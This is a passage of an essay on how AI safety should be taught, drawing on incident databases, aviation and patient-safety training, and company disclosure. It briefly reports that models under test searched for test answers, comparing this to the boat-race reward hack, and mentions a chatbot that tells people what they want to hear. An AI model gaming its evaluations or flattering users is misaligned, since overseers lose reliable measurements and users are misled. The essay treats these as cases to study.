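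Some teaching has also developed without any single event to prompt it. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) tested a classroom exercise in which students each read summaries of ten incidents, picked one that caught their attention and answered short questions about who was responsible, who was harmed and how the incident ended. Any lecturer could run it in an hour. The exercise would be better if it also asked what made the failure possible, which is the question patient safety teachers put first, and if students had less freedom to choose the most striking story.

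Such efforts mainly reach students who already care about safety. Students who wanted to take Harvard's safety course in 2026 had to hand in an assignment by August 5, and doing so did not guarantee admission. That is a reasonable way to run a popular seminar, but adding good electives will not reach the student who takes one machine learning course and then goes to work on a product. A widely noticed event at least reaches the people who teach that course.

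Another objection is that an event teaches the wrong lesson, or only a small part of the right one. Colleges have expanded AI security since the summer, which is the natural response to a break-in. A syllabus built around the attack on Hugging Face could spend its hour on sealing test environments and never mention a medical model that works well on average but badly for one group of patients, or a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear. Japanese medical schools, which taught criminal liability far more often than the investigation of errors, show how recent alarms can shape a syllabus.

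Aviation's history suggests that this need not be permanent. Airline courses began with a few crashes and grew into general training in catching errors, though that took most of two decades. A machine learning lecturer could teach the general lesson at once, because OpenAI concluded that the attack was not only a failure of security. Models under test searched for the answers, much as the program in the boat race circled to collect points. Students who understand why both happened will have learned something about objectives that also applies to future systems.

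Waiting for an accident is a poor plan for people who believe that a serious one could kill many. Marcus complained that the industry meets its problems with "afterthought, rather than forethought", and a field that waits for a disaster before it teaches safety would be doing the same. The 1999 committee did not have to wait, because it could count harm that had already occurred. AI researchers who want a document with the effect of that committee's report would do better to start counting near misses now than to collect more signatures.

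Teachers will depend on companies to reveal such cases. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. Doctors hid their errors for similar reasons. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack exist because OpenAI investigated itself and published the result. A liability law that made other companies regret publishing such findings would also deprive teachers of cases.
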